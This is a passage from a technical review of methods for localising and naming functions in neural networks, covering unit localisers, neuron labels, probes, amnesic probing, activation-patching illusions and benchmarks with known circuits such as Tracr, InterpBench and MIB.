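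The theory-of-mind localiser may have had too few stories, ten of each kind. If a unit's true preference is one standard deviation, its expected t is √(n/2), where n is the number of items of each kind. For ten stories that is about 2.2, below the 2.6 that 1 per cent of units with no preference would exceed by chance. For the 240 sentences in the language localiser it is about 11, far above the corresponding threshold of 2.3. Ten stories are enough to find the corresponding regions of the brain, but in a language model many truly selective units would rank below units that scored high by chance.

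In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used much more material. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 items modelled on earlier brain experiments, and built eight localisers from them. Each localiser selected at most 1 per cent of units, and could return fewer because a unit also had to show a statistically significant difference between conditions. As a control, they removed the same number of units that showed almost no difference. They tested 20 models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

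Removing the selected units lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.14 to 0.35. This loss was only 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) greater than the loss from removing control units. If these estimates are in log-odds, the usual scale for such a model, a system that scored 70 per cent would lose about 5.5 percentage points, of which little more than one would be specific to the selected units. The results for pragmatics were similar, with a total loss of 0.30 and an extra loss of 0.07 relative to the control units.

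The extra loss seems real, but it may not be specific to reasoning about minds. General language scores did not fall credibly, but their change was also not credibly different from the loss in pragmatics. With two of the localisers, removing the units did similar damage to entity tracking, the task of following which object is in which box. Someone who reads a false-belief story also has to remember where the object went. The localisers may therefore have found units that track objects and people, which would help with theory of mind without being dedicated to it.

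### Finding the same units again

Held-out data can show whether a localiser has found a reliable response. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for each phenomenon into two halves, the top units found with each half overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent expected by chance. This rules out luck, but the overlap could still come from quirks that both halves share, because a program generated the BLiMP sentences.

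A harder test is to run the localiser on other collections of sentences about the same phenomena. It selected some of the same units as it did with BLiMP. This overlap was significantly greater than chance but smaller than the overlap between the two halves of BLiMP, so part of what the localiser finds in BLiMP is probably specific to that dataset.

Overlap can also indicate whether a set of units has a more general function. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement between a determiner and a noun ("these books"), between a subject and a verb, and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Units for one kind of agreement overlapped with units for the other two by 15 to 23 per cent on average, compared with 6 to 8 per cent for phenomena that do not involve agreement. They conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for the models.

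Another of their controls makes this less certain. They swapped a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent, not much less than the different kinds of agreement overlapped with one another. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

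Hanna and colleagues compared circuits instead of lists of active units. A circuit is a small set of connections that can perform a task with little help from the rest of the network. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". To test a circuit, they replaced the values outside it with those from "The key on the cabinet" and checked whether the model still preferred "are". The circuit had to recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. Passing this test shows that the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, which ablating a list of units cannot show. The test also uses only replacement values that the network really produces.

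They found circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, and five required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two tasks about form and 0.11 between a task about form and one of the other five. Circuits of equal size with these overlaps would share about 26 and 20 per cent of their connections, so there was no sign of a single network for the form of language. However, circuits for form did better when run on other tasks about form than on the remaining tasks. Low overlap therefore does not prove that two tasks use different mechanisms, since different connections may perform similar functions.

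### Chinese, English and two measures of importance

The choice of measure can change which function seems to have its own neurons. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. In one experiment, they looked for neurons that matter more for Chinese or for English, removed them, and measured the damage in each language on sentences they had not used in the search.

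They ranked neurons in two ways. One ranking used activation alone. The other multiplied a neuron's activation by its gradient, which is how much the model's error changes when the activation changes slightly:

importance = average of |activation × gradient|

For example, a neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 has an importance of 0.1, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 has an importance of 1. The first neuron ranks higher by activation, and the second ranks higher by gradient.

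With the gradient ranking, removing Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing English neurons harmed English significantly more in only five. When Wu and colleagues tried the activation ranking on nine of the models, each language passed this test in seven. The asymmetry had disappeared, although they describe it as reversed. A researcher who had used only gradients might have concluded that Chinese has its own neurons in these models and English mostly does not.

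Part of the asymmetry may arise because Chinese is easier to disrupt. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing Chinese neurons raised the error on Chinese by 8.8 more than on English, and removing English neurons also raised it more on Chinese, by 4.2. If removing either set added 6.5 to the error on Chinese regardless of language preference, both languages would have the same remaining preference, 2.3. Adding the two languages' scores cancels out a constant increase like this, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. These results are better evidence that some neurons are language-specific than that Chinese and English differ.

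The gradient ranking is less independent of the ablation test than the activation ranking. Activation multiplied by gradient estimates how much the error would change if the neuron were set to zero, so the gradient ranking comes close to choosing neurons by the damage that ablating them would cause. If ablating neurons chosen by activation alone also causes selective damage, that is more independent confirmation.

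The selection method affected other results in the audit too. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how steadily their activation rose or fell with the size of a number, they found none that peaked at a middle value. That criterion excludes such neurons almost by definition, and a more flexible one revealed them in every model. Choosing the best neurons also inflated the measured selectivity of single neurons for concepts such as Paris, which fell from about 6 to about 2 on new data in a representative model.

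Wu and colleagues found only one result that held in every model. A probe could predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations, explaining 43 to 68 per cent of the variation, compared with almost none when they shuffled the locations. Because the result held across 17 models, it is unlikely to be a fluke of one. But the shuffled comparison doesn't show how much of this information the layers learned, and in Pythia-160m even randomised layers preserved much of it.

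## Naming neurons and directions from what activates them

A localiser starts from a function and picks out the units that respond to it. Researchers also start from a neuron, look at the inputs that activate it and give it a name such as "lamp detector". This is an inference from activity to function, like reverse inference in Broca's region, and it fails if the neuron is also active for other reasons.

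### Scoring a label by overlap

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced a way to score such names. They studied networks that classify photographs. A unit in these networks has a separate activation for each position in the image, so a researcher can see where in a photograph it is active. They gathered images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested every unit against 1,197 concepts.

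For each unit, they found the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceeded, counting every position in every image. They marked the region of each image above this threshold and compared it with the region that people had labelled:

overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

For example, a unit might be active on 1,000 pixels across all the images, and people might have labelled 2,000 pixels as lamps. If 300 pixels are in both regions, 2,700 are in at least one, and the overlap is 300 / 2,700, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its overlap exceeded 0.04, so this unit would count as a lamp detector, although 70 per cent of its active pixels lie outside lamps. With regions of these sizes, 116 shared pixels would be enough.

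The cut-off is this low partly because of the threshold. If a unit's active region covers 0.5 per cent of all pixels and a concept covers 5 per cent, the overlap score can't exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. The same score can therefore mean a near-perfect match for a common concept and a poor match for a rare one. Bau and colleagues found that the cut-off did not affect how networks ranked against each other, and the score is better suited to comparing networks than to confirming a particular label.

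They also asked people to check the labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier, by judging whether a phrase described most of the patches that most strongly activated each unit. In the last of five layers, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent, because the image collection had no names for many simple patterns. These percentages cover only units that people had already found interpretable (194 of 256 in the last layer). The raters saw only the patches that produced the strongest responses, so they could not reject a label because a unit responded more weakly to something else.

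Another experiment tested whether it makes sense to name single units. An earlier study had reported that random combinations of units look just as meaningful. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last tested layer with 256 random combinations of them, chosen so that no information was lost and the network could still classify exactly as before. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concluded that single units are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of directions. Naming single neurons therefore makes sense in these networks, although any particular name may still be wrong.

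### One label, several concepts

A unit can pass the test for several concepts, but Network Dissection keeps only the one with the highest score. The invented unit above might have the following results.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Shared with the unit | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | 2,000 | 300 | 0.11 |
| Bicycle wheel | 1,500 | 200 | 0.09 |
| Clock | 1,200 | 150 | 0.07 |

All three concepts pass, but the results list the unit as a lamp detector. A reader who saw only that label would not know that the unit was also active on wheels and clocks, or that 350 of its 1,000 active pixels lay on none of the three. Bau and colleagues show real units that behave like this, one that responds to both horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

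A layer of 256 neurons can give at most 256 concepts a neuron of their own, so if the network needs more concepts, some must share neurons. Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) searched TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, for neurons that respond to only one concept. Neuroscientists call a hypothetical neuron of this kind a "grandmother cell". Knauer and Rodner gave the model records of emergency patients and used diagnostic codes as the concepts.

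Knauer and Rodner scored each of TabPFN's 2,304 neurons on how unusually informative it was about each diagnosis, compared with the other neurons. They then divided the neuron's score for one diagnosis by the sum of its scores for all of them. A result of 1 would mean the neuron stood out for that diagnosis alone. Most neurons were not selective, and the highest value was 0.73, for a neuron linked to congenital malformations. The best neurons were statistically significant in two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that they found no grandmother cells and that a shorter list of concepts would tend to produce higher scores.

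### The same neuron in four datasets

A label also depends on which inputs the researcher tries. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one source would have found a clear pattern and confidently given the neuron a misleading name.

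Bolukbasi and colleagues tested how common this was by showing annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how each set was chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those with the highest activation along a random direction, and some contained randomly chosen sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
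| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random sentences seldom produced these patterns, so the patterns were not just imagined. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random directions also looked as meaningful as neurons, the opposite of what Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet. This may be because the BERT "neurons" are positions in a layer's output vector, which the network does not have to process one at a time, whereas AlexNet sets each unit's negative values to zero separately.

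Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing patterns to three causes. First, sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences at the far end of any direction differ from source to source. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so ten sentences at the far end are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others.

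A few odd sentences can also determine the names given to many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten most activating sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1 per cent of Quora sentences that lay farthest from the rest accounted for 48 per cent of all top-ten places. Removing these sentences did not solve the problem.

Some directions keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs of a neuron and a word, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, compared with almost none expected by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label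 on several datasets, which would have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

Mixing sources in one dataset also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a large collection of varied texts to study neurons that promote a particular next word. Misleading labels should be less likely here because the prompts that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of the collection, and because a neuron tied to one output word is more likely to behave consistently. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text, and it did not examine weaker activations.

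### What a statistical guarantee covers

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer mathematical guarantees for neuron labels. They treat naming a neuron as machine learning in reverse, because it means searching a list of human labels for the one that best matches a neuron, whereas training means searching for a network that matches a human label. They can therefore use existing results on how far a score from a sample can differ from the true score.

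If the measure of similarity is accuracy (the share of images on which neuron and label agree), every label's measured score lies within this margin of its true score, with probability at least 1 − δ:

margin = √[ln(2C / δ) / 2n]

Here C is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of images. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023. The chosen label may be worse than the best one on the list by at most twice the margin, or about 5 percentage points.

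For the overlap score, n counts only the images in which the neuron is active or the concept is present. If 600 of the 10,000 images meet this condition, the margin grows to 0.094, and the chosen label could score 0.19 below the best one. That gap is large compared with Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 for this score, although Network Dissection counted pixels rather than whole images.

A score with a tight margin can still be a poor measure of how well a label fits a neuron. Yan and colleagues simulated a case equivalent to a concept that appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a neuron that is active on 500, including nine of those ten. The neuron and the label agree on 9,508 images, so accuracy is 95 per cent, but 491 of the 500 images that activate the neuron don't contain the concept. A label for something that appears in none of the images would also score 95 per cent.

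The second guarantee concerns stability. Yan and colleagues draw 100 new samples from the same set of images, allowing repeats, and name the neuron again for each sample. They collect the most frequent names until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. This gives a short list of candidates with a calculated probability of including the right one. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete names than a newer method that uses a model trained on captioned images. The newer method's names were more varied and included odd ones such as "bibliographic".

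The calculation assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidates, that it beats every rival by a known margin, and that the images are independent samples of the inputs that matter. It also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same images, so any peculiarity of those images will recur in most runs. The guarantees protect against having too few examples, but not against having unrepresentative ones. If someone applied the procedure to neuron 221 using only Quora questions, for instance, it would probably return "meanings of songs" repeatedly.

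### Passing the test without understanding the feature

Other researchers test labels indirectly, by checking whether people can predict what will activate a unit. In a common version, participants see images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly, where guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

As a control, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating images with mid-range ones, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so scores should have fallen to 50 per cent. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials with ResNet-50, and in 53.6 per cent of 1,840 trials with ViT-B/32, a classifier of a different design. They could use the weakly activating images to work out what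 the unit did not respond to, then choose the new image that lacked it. For example, if the weakly activating images all showed corn, the new image without corn was more likely to be correct.

The original study had given ResNet-50 a score of 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 a score of 80 per cent. Colin and colleagues point out that the ranking reverses when one subtracts each model's own baseline, which leaves about 23 and 26 points. Subtraction is a crude correction, though, because ResNet-50 also had less room to improve. If people who understand a unit always answer correctly and the rest score at the baseline, the share who understand is

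(score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

This gives 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie. The control is good evidence against the original ranking, but only weak evidence that the ranking should be reversed.

Colin and colleagues then designed tests with no answer options to eliminate. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The features were directions from sparse autoencoders in six models. Participants' confidence in a name was a poor guide to whether it was right. They felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model trained without labels, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model.

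### What a probe measures

Single neurons often take part in several concepts, so many researchers name groups of neurons or directions instead. For example, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) found in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* that the days of the week share a core set of neurons in a language model, and a few extra neurons distinguish one day from another. Naming just one of the core neurons would not capture this arrangement.

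Shafran and colleagues test each group in two ways. For detection, they check whether the group is more active on sentences that fit its description than on neutral ones. For steering, they amplify the group and check whether the model's text moves towards the concept. Their groups did about as well as published sparse autoencoders on detection but better on steering. Two methods can therefore find directions whose names predict activity about equally well but whose effects on the output differ in size.

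The gap between activity and effect matters most for probes, which researchers have used more than any other method to find a direction for a chosen property. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations h₁ to hₙ:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, then adjusts the weights and the constant b, without changing the network, until positive scores match one label and negative scores the other. The researcher then measures accuracy on new inputs.

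The direction A − B from the start is an example. It was 4 for both contracts and 0 for both recipes, so a probe with those weights and b = −2 gives +2 for the contracts and −2 for the recipes, and classifies all four texts correctly. But suppose the later layers read only neuron B, which is active only on French texts. They then receive information about whether the text is French, but not about whether it is a contract. The probe is still perfectly accurate because it also reads neuron A.

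In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between evidence and claim, and use a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If a probe on some layer predicts refusals, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute it, since an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the activations and the decision. If changing the activations increased refusals, that would show an effect under the conditions tested, but not that this is the only mechanism, or that the change would work on new kinds of request. Establishing what would have happened with one particular prompt is harder still. *Position* applies the same reasoning to automatic descriptions of directions, which predict when a direction is active (and can do so even in random networks) without showing what it does.

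### Removing what the probe found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information that probes find. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction it relied on from every activation vector:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

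In the example, one round isn't enough. Removing the direction A − B leaves both neurons at 5 for the French contract, 2 for the English contract, 3 for the French recipe and 0 for the English recipe. A second probe that classifies anything above 1 as a contract is still right for three of the four texts. A second round deletes everything that remains, including the information about French. Because the procedure can remove more than the property it targets, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

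They applied this to the 768 numbers in BERT's last layer and measured how often the model then predicted the right word. The intact model was right 94 per cent of the time. All figures except the numbers of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
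| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify where phrases began and ended much better than guessing, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than removing random directions, so BERT probably does use it at this stage. The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence, because the procedure deleted 738 of 768 directions and deleting that many at random was almost as damaging.

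Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal. This is weak evidence because, with only six properties, a correlation would have had to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant. The phrase results are more persuasive because a single clear case is enough to show that information can be present without being used.

The evidence from this experiment is limited, partly because BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why it was so often right. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2 per cent. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point, so BERT may make slight use of phrase boundaries when the task is harder. Earlier layers may also have used the information before it reached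 the last one, and the procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect.

### A pathway the network leaves idle

Amnesic probing deletes information. Patching replaces it with information from another input, which seems to be a more direct test of use. If h holds the activations for the current input and h′ those for the other, a patch along a direction v of length 1 gives

new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

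Only the component along v changes. If the network then behaves as if it had received the other input, this suggests, but does not prove, that it stores the difference between the inputs along v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show that this can be wrong. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x. The output is the sum of these values weighted by 0, 2 and 1, so it equals x. The table shows what happens when the current input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5.

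| Direction patched | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 in equal parts | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 3 carries the signal, and patching it works as expected. Patching the combination of units 1 and 2 works just as well, although neither normally contributes to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and unit 2 is connected to the output but is always 0. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from unit 1 and writes half of it into unit 2, which activates a pathway the network never uses.

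Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that some parts of the model detect the position of the repeated name and that other parts use this signal to choose the name that wasn't repeated. A layer of 3,072 neurons lies between these parts but seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for the direction in this layer that best switched the signal when patched. They did the same in the running total to which every layer adds its output, then tested both directions on sentences with new names and wording.

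| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Predictions switched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best direction in the neuron layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All 3,072 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running total | 123.6% | 54.8% |

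A loss of 100 per cent means that the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a higher figure means that it prefers the wrong one. The direction in the neuron layer lost most of its effect without the part that later layers can't read. Patching the entire layer, which should transfer everything stored there, slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running total passed both checks. (The checks are not quite identical, because no direction in the running total is invisible to everything later. The team removed only what three key components could not read.)

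The researchers also replaced the neuron layer's weights with random ones and found a direction there with an even stronger effect. A layer with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't be storing the position of a name. A successful patch is therefore not enough to show where that position is stored.

The same reasoning may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing the weights of one layer, even a layer that doesn't seem to store the fact. For example, they can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are closely related to patches along one direction, and could work by activating a dormant pathway in almost any suitable layer.

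### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. On this view, the patches reveal facts about the network's geometry and are not misleading.

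They support this with the three-unit network. Unit 3, the faithful direction, is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the faithful direction would also count as an illusion by this test.

That result depends on the length of the remainder. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. Once rescaled, the remainder moves the output to 5 and the faithful direction passes, although Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse. But the illusory direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. The output depends on only one combination of the three units, so the remainders of the two directions point the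 same way and the test does not separate them. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network. In GPT-2, the neuron layer affects the rest of the model through as many as 768 combinations, and the failure of the full-layer patch doesn't depend on splitting a direction.

The reply's other objections concern the experiments. Predictions switched in 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They also note that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a loss of about 50 per cent. That example is extreme, because GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1. A loss of 46.7 per cent reduces this to about 6 to 1, which is a real change even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share such a signal, and that three with this much influence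 would switch the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may only force one particular answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the search performs when researchers train it on many examples and test it on others.

The two teams disagree less about GPT-2 than about what to call the result. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the neuron layer holds hardly any information about the position of the names, while a direction in the running total switched about 70 per cent of predictions. The teams still dispute whether a direction like the one in the neuron layer could be a genuine second copy of the signal, which something else in the layer normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible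 because such directions should exist in nearly every neuron layer between two communicating parts, and the result with random weights supports them. A researcher who finds a direction by patching can also patch the whole layer. If that has no effect, the direction can be used to control the network but is probably not where the network keeps the information.

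## Networks whose mechanism is known in advance

Researchers who choose a mechanism and build it into a network's weights know what each component does, so they can check whether a localisation method gives the right answer. Such networks are the field's closest equivalent to a stained section. They also have an advantage over histology, which shows where an area ends but not what it does. However, the answer applies only to the built network, and researchers want to understand trained ones.

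### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program must be written in RASP, a small language whose operations match a transformer's two main kinds of component. Tracr turns each operation on single positions into an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each position in the text separately. It turns each operation that selects some positions and averages a value over them into an attention head, which moves information between positions. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the network's running total (the residual stream), so the variables never mix.

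One example program calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". It first marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. At each position, it then averages the marks up to and including that position. The table shows how the compiled network processes the letters x, a, c, x.

| Component | Function | Values written at x, a, c, x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First attention layer | None | – |
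| First MLP layer | Marks each x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Second attention layer | Averages the marks so far | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Second MLP layer | None | – |

Two layers do nothing because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers whether or not the program needs them. A method that assigns a function to either layer is therefore wrong.

The example also shows the limits of probes and ablation. A probe could distinguish "a" from "c" at every layer, because the input letters stay in the running total, but the program never uses that difference. Switching off either the first MLP layer or the second attention layer makes the output 0 everywhere. Ablation would correctly show that both layers matter, but not that the MLP layer marks letters and the attention layer averages.

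### Training a network around a known circuit

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits with more natural weights. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for the two-name task, in which a model must name Mary, not John, as the recipient of the milk.

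They assigned each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced a step's value with the one it takes on a second input, in both the program and the network, and penalised the network if its output then differed from the program's.

This penalty alone does not guarantee the intended circuit. Suppose the program calculates 3x + 2, and the network adds three parts, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x, of which only A belongs to the circuit. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. If A takes its value from x = 2, the output is 8 + 1 − 1 = 8, as in the program. But if only B takes its value from x = 2, the output is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so B affects the result even though it is outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for changes in the output caused by parts outside the circuit. They trained each network until it passed all the tests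 of both kinds on separate validation inputs.

Gupta and colleagues accept that their known circuits may not be entirely correct. When they replaced parts outside the circuit with their average values, the output did not change, but setting those parts to zero sometimes changed it. A part that always adds the same constant would behave this way, because replacing its value with the average, or with its value on another input, changes nothing, while zeroing removes the constant. They note, though, that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

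### Scores against a known circuit

Most methods for finding circuits give every connection a score. Researchers usually evaluate these methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. If the true connections score 0.9 and 0.4 and the others score 0.5 and 0.1, the true connection scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average.

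Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of their networks. One, ACDC, replaces the values that pass along connections and discards the connections where this makes little difference. Another, subnetwork probing, trains a mask that hides as many components as possible. A third, edge attribution patching, saves time by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient instead of making each replacement. The gradient ranking of Chinese and English neurons used a similar calculation.

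This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the output equals a component's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Replacing an activation of 3 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refined version averages the gradient at several points between 0 and 3. At activations of 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The estimate is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1.

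ACDC beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, showed little difference between them. The simple gradient estimate did poorly, but the averaged version was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

The simple estimate may have done poorly because of how Gupta and colleagues built the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to make no errors. A method that relies on one gradient could therefore do worse here than in an ordinary network.

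### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared a wider range of methods on five models. One is a six-layer network they built with a known circuit for the task with two names. The others (GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1) are ordinary language models whose circuits are unknown.

For the ordinary models, the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

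faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is the strength of the preference for the right answer over the answer to a second input. In the empty circuit, every component takes its value from the second input. If the preference is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for a proposed circuit, faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculated faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1, so the best possible score is 0.

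The table gives results for the task with two names. Higher scores are better in the first column, and lower scores are better in the other two.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 (distance) | Qwen-2.5 (distance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact replacement of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gradient estimate, average value substituted | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimate, value from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
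| Averaged gradients, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Averaged gradients, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Similarity between components' vectors | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Gradient estimate for neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The best method scored only 0.81 on the known circuit. Small differences in that column mean little, because it covers only one network and random scoring gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

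Exact replacement gave the most surprising result. It came closest to GPT-2's behaviour, but on the known circuit its AUROC was 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow. Using too few examples would make the scores noisier and pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so it doesn't easily explain a result this far below 0.5. They also point out that the method tests one connection at a time, which may not predict what happens when several are missing.

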